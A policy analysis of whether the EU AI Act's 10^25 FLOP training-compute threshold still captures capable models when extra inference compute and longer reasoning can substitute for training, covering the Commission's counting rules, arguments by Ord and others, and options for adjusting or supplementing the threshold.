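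Many everyday tasks have no such check. OpenAI reportedly found little improvement in personal writing and editing when it compared o1-preview with GPT-4o. Epoch AI found essentially no gain from reasoning on about 10% of the benchmarks for which it had suitable pairs of models. But on AidanBench, which tests creative answers to open-ended questions, o1 and even the small o3-mini beat GPT-4.5, which is known for good writing and probably had more training compute. Epoch AI concludes that it is still hard to predict how much reasoning will help on a particular benchmark.

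## What a training-compute threshold still shows

A model that reasons for longer can sometimes match one trained with ten times the compute. How much this weakens the 10^25 FLOP presumption depends partly on whether the count includes the large amount of inference compute that developers use during training.

### Which inference counts as training

In an annex to its guidelines, the European Commission asks providers to count, as a general rule, all compute that "contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities". Computation that directly changes the weights always counts. The annex gives examples of what to include and leave out, and the Commission may change the list of exclusions as technology evolves.

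| Computation | Does it count? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Weight updates in pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Yes | Rule on changes to the weights |
| Attempts the model generates during reinforcement learning | Very probably | General rule |
| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded samples | Yes | Explicit |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No | Explicit |
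| Training a teacher model whose outputs the new model learns from | No | Explicit |
| Training reward models, which score attempts | No | Explicit |
| Evaluations and red-teaming | No | Explicit |
| Answering users | No | Implied by the Act and Recital 111 |

Inference can make up most of the training-compute count because the compute used to generate discarded samples is included. In the Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, and all 100 count. Generating a token takes two operations per weight, and training on one takes six. If the samples are equally long, generating all 100 takes 200 units of computation and training on 10 takes 60, so inference is 77% of the total.

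The annex doesn't mention reinforcement learning by name, but its weight adjustments clearly count. The attempts the model generates very probably count too, since the training couldn't happen without them and they closely resemble private synthetic data.

The annex also does not mention computation used to answer users. Recital 111 limits the count to activities before deployment, so ordinary use falls outside it. Without that limit, the general rule might cover such use, because longer reasoning adds to what a model can do. The position is less clear if a provider later trains the model on answers it generated for customers. Those answers are then private synthetic data, and the wording seems to cover the computation that produced them, although the provider would have used it anyway.

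Inference therefore generally counts as training when a developer uses the results to change the weights. The exclusions leave a gap for synthetic data that is made public. If a provider trains a model with 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP and uses another 10^24 to generate private reasoning examples for it, the total is 1.05 × 10^25, just above the threshold. If the provider makes the examples public, the counted total falls to 9.5 × 10^24, below the threshold. The Commission excludes public synthetic data because developers may be unable to tell it from other public data.

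The exclusion of a teacher model's training compute could matter more. A developer could train a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, use 10^24 to have it write long solutions to problems, and use another 8 × 10^24 to train a new model from scratch on those solutions. The new model's total would be 9 × 10^24, although the whole process took 1.7 × 10^25. If the developer continued training from the first model's weights instead, the first model's training would also count.

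### Inference after release and inside training

Toby Ord, a researcher at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, argues in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025) that the consequences for regulation depend on whether developers use the extra inference compute after release or during training.

If most of it goes into answering users, a threshold based on training compute can miss capable models. In his example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP uses 10,000 times more inference compute and performs like one trained with 10^27. This roughly follows from a rule of thumb in an earlier version of the argument, which Forethought published in February 2025:

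effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. The rule gives an exponent of 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8, or about 6 × 10^26 FLOP.

Ord expects the problem to appear first on a few important tasks, where someone can use perhaps 100,000 times the usual compute. If every answer takes 100 times as much compute, the same chips can handle only a hundredth as many tasks, which would slow any effect on the economy. But it wouldn't stop someone who needs only a few answers about how to obtain a chemical or biological weapon.

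If developers use the extra inference during training, a training-compute threshold still covers most of it. Ord cites a report that xAI used about as much compute for reinforcement learning on Grok 4 as for pre-training, which would roughly double the model's total training compute.

He is more concerned about a loop in which a developer improves a model's answers with extra inference compute, trains a new model to give the same answers without it, and repeats. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go this way. In each round, the program played 25,000 games against itself while searching ahead, then learned to predict the moves the search had chosen. After 40 days it had an Elo rating (a measure of playing strength) of 5,185, compared with the low 3,000s for the best human players. Even without search, the final network played at 3,055.

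Ord doesn't know whether this training loop would work for language models, since the gains might stop after a few rounds. If it worked, he expects the training to exceed the Act's threshold, but the Act would require oversight only once the model was on the EU market. Until then, a company could improve its internal models without outsiders knowing, which he thinks may be a reason to regulate companies instead of individual models. The exclusion for teacher models makes it less certain that the loop would exceed the threshold, because a developer that starts each round with a new model doesn't have to add up the compute from all the rounds.

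Ord became more cautious during 2025 about how far inference scaling weakens training-compute thresholds. In the February version, from Forethought, he wrote that rapid growth of inference after release would "derail" governance through these thresholds. In the October version, he wrote that it would "potentially undermine" such governance. Both versions include the example of the 10^24 FLOP model. In October, he added that models trained with a lot of compute can also use more inference compute, so the most capable models will probably still be those with large amounts of compute behind them. For this reason, among others, he doesn't conclude that regulators should abandon the thresholds.

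### Two defences of the threshold

MIRI's Technical Governance Team has proposed an international agreement that would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval for those above 10^22. If inference compute could easily replace training compute, developers could get around both limits. Ruiloba Portilla examined this objection, though his conclusions are not necessarily MIRI's.

Ruiloba Portilla estimates that each factor of ten in training compute is worth 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference, which almost exactly matches Ord's rule, since 1 / 1.4 is about 0.7. At that rate, 10,000 times more inference would take a model from 10^24 to about 7 × 10^26 effective FLOP. He doubts that the trade-off extends that far, given the diminishing returns in his data, and he measured it over only a factor of ten in training compute. Models with more training compute also scored higher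 at any given token budget.

Ruiloba Portilla concludes that the evidence weakens Ord's argument about inference after release, but that the argument about training loops remains a challenge. His data are limited. Training compute for most closed models is an outside estimate, and most of the benchmarks cover science, mathematics and programming. He didn't study repeated attempts with a way to select the best one, which is how some of the largest increases in inference compute have improved results. He also averaged the ten best scores in each group, which doesn't show how often a model from a lower group beats one from a higher group. That overlap matters because a legal presumption applies to individual models.

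The Joint Research Centre also commissioned an outside study of the threshold, *Training Compute Thresholds* by Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), which doesn't represent the Commission's position. The researchers accept that the correlation between pre-training compute and capabilities has weakened. They still consider training compute the best measure available before release, because developers can estimate it in advance, outsiders can check it, and it rises with the money spent.

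They treat inference after release as outside the scope of a threshold for developers, because a model's users adopt these techniques "downstream". This reasoning applies to a customer who writes software to run a model a thousand times, but it applies less well to effort settings, because providers train models to respond to these settings and sell the result.

Erben and colleagues would count inference as part of training compute when it produces material tailored to the model's current state. In their example, AlphaGo Zero, generating one move through search took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP and training on that move took about 10^11, so counting only weight updates would have missed more than 99% of the computation.

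They recommend using the threshold to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, not to track a fixed level of capability. They rely on the Commission's power under Article 51(1)(b) to designate smaller models that turn out to be risky.

### A fixed threshold and a moving frontier

The 10^25 threshold is a fixed number, but the European Commission says it does not treat the level of high-impact capabilities as fixed. An improvement that helps all models equally therefore raises both the standard and the candidate's score.

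This is easier to see with the straight-line relationship between scores and the logarithm of compute. The gap between a reference model r and a candidate c is

S_r − S_c = a × log₁₀(C_r / C_c) + b_r × log₁₀(m_r) − b_c × log₁₀(m_c)

Here C is training compute, a is again the points gained from ten times more training compute, and b is the points gained from ten times more inference compute. For each model, m is its inference compute as a multiple of a shared starting budget. Suppose again that a is 12, and that the reference model had ten times as much training compute as the other model.

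| Case | Reference: b, m | Candidate: b, m | Reference leads by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither uses extra inference | 6, 1 | 6, 1 | 12 points |
| Both use 100 times more and gain equally | 6, 100 | 6, 100 | 12 |
| Only the candidate uses more | 6, 1 | 6, 100 | 0 |
| Both use more, and the candidate gains more | 3, 100 | 9, 100 | 0 |
| Both use more, and the reference gains more | 9, 100 | 3, 100 | 24 |

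If longer reasoning improves two models equally, the one trained with more compute stays ahead. Ord's model trained with 10^24 FLOP may, by reasoning for longer, perform like one trained with 10^27 FLOP that answers immediately. But the larger model can reason for longer too, and when it does, the smaller model still falls short of the frontier as the Act defines it.

Ord's argument is stronger against a threshold meant to identify dangerous models. The February version from Forethought says such thresholds are meant to separate AI systems that could be dangerous from those that can't. MIRI's proposed agreement is likewise meant to keep everyone below a certain level. If longer reasoning enables a model trained with 10^24 FLOP to help design a weapon, that model is dangerous even if a larger one could help more. The Act avoids much of this objection by defining systemic risk relative to the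 frontier, but a model doesn't become safer when a competitor overtakes it.

Even if the order still holds, 10^25 FLOP may be the wrong threshold. Erben and colleagues estimate that training compute for notable models grew four to five times a year between 2018 and 2024. At that rate, the largest training runs would use 16 to 25 times as much compute as the largest runs two years earlier. A fixed threshold therefore includes more and more models that are well behind the frontier, whether or not they are reasoning models.

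The order can change when models gain different amounts from inference. On GIM, for example, Claude Opus 4.6 gained about one and a half times as much from higher effort as GPT-5.4. Neither company has published its model's training compute, so the difference can't show whether training compute affects the gain. OpenAI's two gpt-oss models are more informative, but the larger model gained more on some benchmarks and the smaller one on others. Ruiloba Portilla calculated each model's gain from only two scores, at low and high effort, so each comparison between two models depends on four scores.

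The order can also appear to change because the budgets differ, as in the table's third case. Many claims that small models have caught up are based on comparing a model that reasons with one that doesn't. Epoch AI's estimate of a tenfold compute-equivalent gain is based on this kind of comparison.

Conversely, a large older model without a reasoning mode can fall under the presumption while a reasoning model with a tenth of its training compute scores just as well and stays below the threshold. This problem should become less common as developers train nearly all their leading models to reason.

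### Newer models are not always larger ones

AISI found that newer models make better use of large token budgets than older ones, so the gap between generations is wider at high budgets. This doesn't establish that models trained with more compute also pull further ahead at high budgets, because the finding concerns release dates and the developers haven't published training compute for the six models in AISI's main experiment.

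If the newer models also had more training compute, a training-compute threshold might separate them from older models even better at high inference budgets. But if they improved mainly because developers taught them to recover from errors and manage long tasks, two models with the same training compute could have very different inference-scaling curves, and the finding would count against the threshold. The second explanation is at least plausible, since GPT-5 used less training compute than the older GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's analysis.

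Ruiloba Portilla's data don't settle the question either, because the points gained per tenfold increase in tokens rose over time on some benchmarks and fell on others. To separate the effects of age and training compute, researchers would need several models of different sizes from the same developer, trained with similar methods and tested at the same budgets. The two gpt-oss models provide a very small version of that experiment.

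### Moving the threshold

Lowering the threshold to 10^24 FLOP would cover more of the models that can approach the frontier through longer reasoning. The Commission could do this through a delegated act under Article 51(3), whose list of reasons for an adjustment isn't exhaustive.

A lower threshold would burden both providers and the regulator. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that training a model with 10^25 FLOP costs about $7 million. If cost falls in proportion, a 10^24 threshold would affect models that cost about $700,000 to train, many of them nowhere near the frontier. The AI Office might struggle even with the present threshold. The study's projections for dates between August 2025 and August 2026 range from 25 to 2,007 models above 10^25 FLOP.

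Lowering the threshold also wouldn't correct the order of models. If reasoning helps all models equally, the relative definition needs no adjustment. If it helps some more than others, a lower threshold includes the small models that gain a lot, but also all the small models that don't.

Erben and colleagues would instead raise the threshold to 10^26 FLOP so that evaluators could concentrate on fewer models. Models trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP would then no longer fall under the presumption. By Ruiloba Portilla's figures, a model at the bottom of that range needs only about 14 to 25 times as many tokens to match one at the top. The Commission would have to find such models itself and justify designating them.

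The study also considers tying the threshold to the frontier, for example at a tenth of the largest known training run. A moving threshold would suit the Act's relative definition better than a fixed one. But a provider planning a model couldn't be sure whether it would be above the threshold at release, and leading companies could influence the threshold through what they disclose about their training runs.

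Ord describes a two-part threshold that would cover all models above 10^26 FLOP of pre-training, and models above a lower level, such as 10^24, if their developers trained them to use a lot of inference compute. He acknowledges that this would add complexity and make the threshold less clear. Because most new leading models have reasoning modes, it would also work much like lowering the threshold to 10^24.

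### Adding inference to the count

Another option is to add inference compute to the training total, but regulators would first have to decide which inference to count. Counting all the inference run for users would measure a model's popularity. A model with 50 billion active parameters that processes a quadrillion tokens uses about 10^26 FLOP, ten times the current threshold, even if every answer is short and simple.

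A threshold that also counted the compute used per answer would track capability more closely. Under Ord's rule of thumb, a model trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP has an effective total of 1.5 × 10^25 with ten times the normal inference and 7.5 × 10^25 with a hundred times. The same model is below the threshold with normal inference but above it with either larger amount. The rule needs a definition of "normal", and its exponent of 0.7 can't be right for every task, since HealthBench scores hardly change with extra tokens.

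The February version from Forethought objects that existing thresholds regulate dangerous things, while this one would depend on how people use them. For open-weight models, the provider may not know how much inference compute people use. The change might also require amending the Act, because Article 51(2) refers to computation used for training. The Commission could more easily add a separate indicator, such as how much a model's score improves between two stated budgets, though measuring that would require testing the model.

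### Testing at declared budgets

Capability tests directly measure what the EU Act's definition is about. Ord suggests that regulators might rely on these tests more and assume large inference budgets when using them. He thinks this is possible under the Act but not under California's law on frontier models.

Caparelli Piochi's *The Inference Gap* proposes that providers declare inference budgets and that evaluators test models at several of them. Declaring a budget would take a provider very little effort, because it already sets token limits and effort levels. The declaration would also stop a provider from quietly comparing its model's default score with a competitor's best score. But a provider could declare a low budget, and users of open weights could ignore it, so evaluators should also test at least one budget above the declared maximum.

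Testing at several budgets costs much more than declaring them. Suppose a model costs $5 per million tokens and an evaluator runs 100 tasks at budgets of 10,000, 100,000, 1 million and 10 million tokens per task. If the model uses each budget in full, one round costs $5,555, and 90% of that is spent on the largest budget. Running five rounds to reduce the effect of chance costs nearly $28,000 for one benchmark. A frontier developer can afford that, but it is far above the $1,000 per benchmark that Hobbhahn and colleagues propose as a guideline.

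Tests also come late, because a provider first estimates training compute before there is a model to test. The AI Office can therefore still use a threshold to identify which models to prepare for, and use tests later to measure how capable they are.

Regulators can also use the two measures to check each other. Erben and colleagues suggest investigating models that perform unusually well for their reported training compute, since their providers may have under-reported it. Longer reasoning can produce the same pattern, so this check works only if the regulator knows how much inference compute the model used to get its score.

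### Controlling access to inference

Regulators could also try to monitor or restrict large amounts of inference. Training runs are comparatively easy to find because they occupy so much hardware for so long. Under the European Commission's assumptions for NVIDIA's H100 chip (989 trillion operations per second at 50% utilisation), a training run of 10^25 FLOP would occupy 20,000 chips for about 12 days.

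Processing 10 million tokens with 100 billion active parameters takes about 2 × 10^18 FLOP, which one such chip could do in 67 minutes. Generating text usually uses a chip less efficiently than training does, but even at a tenth of that speed the job would take about 11 hours. Nobody monitoring data centres would notice the job among ordinary commercial work.

Inference can also run across many locations, so Ord expects data-centre monitoring, identity checks on cloud customers and chip export controls to become less effective. Erben and colleagues add that about 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so the EU would need other countries' cooperation to get information from the operators there.

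The provider of a closed model sees every request to its own service and can cap token budgets or verify customers who want very large ones, though this somewhat reduces customers' privacy and hinders some legitimate research. It can't easily stop someone from splitting a job across several accounts. People who download a model's weights can run it without going through a provider, so the key decision is whether to release the weights. The developer has to make that decision before knowing how much inference compute other people will use.
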